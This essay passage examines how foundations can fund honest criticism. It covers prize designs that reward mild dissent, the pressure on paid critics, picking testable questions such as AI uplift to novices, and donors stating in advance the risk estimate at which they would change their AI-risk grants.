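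Prizes can favour mild dissent even when the judges are honest. Suppose a foundation's judges put a risk at 20%. One entrant argues for 15% and persuades half of them, lowering their average estimate by 2.5 points. Another argues for 1% but persuades only one judge in 20, lowering the average by about one point. If the prize goes to the entrant who changes the average most, the milder one wins, even if the bolder one is right. Outside judges could reduce this problem, particularly if known sceptics chose some of them.

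Paying critics can also weaken their criticism, because a researcher who lives on a foundation's grants may soften an objection to keep them. The foundation can then point to its paid critics as proof of its openness. Hall and Muller faced less of this pressure because both had salaries from elsewhere. But critics without such jobs need someone to pay them, and unpaid criticism tends to come from people with spare time or a grudge. To reduce the pressure, a foundation could pay the whole fee in advance through a third party and promise not to consider the result when the critic next applies for funding.

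The question itself made a large difference. The temperature record was public and other groups had already analysed it, so a distorted answer would have been easy to expose. Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners* (2020) similarly concluded that the contest's collaborations did worse the further they strayed from a focused factual question. Whether humans will be extinct by 2100 is very far from that kind of question. Whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is much closer, and funders who disagree about AI could test it together within a year.

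*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a decade-long debate, and that larger programmes need substantial, longer-term funding. Foundations can provide this because they can commit money for years. But a foundation that can end the programme after an unwelcome first result has the same power over it that the Arnold Foundation had over NuSI.

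Even a fair test may not change where the money goes. One of FRI's sceptics said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. A donor who agrees could accept almost all of the sceptics' arguments and keep making the same grants. For the test to affect those grants, the donor would have to state beforehand the estimate below which it would move money elsewhere.
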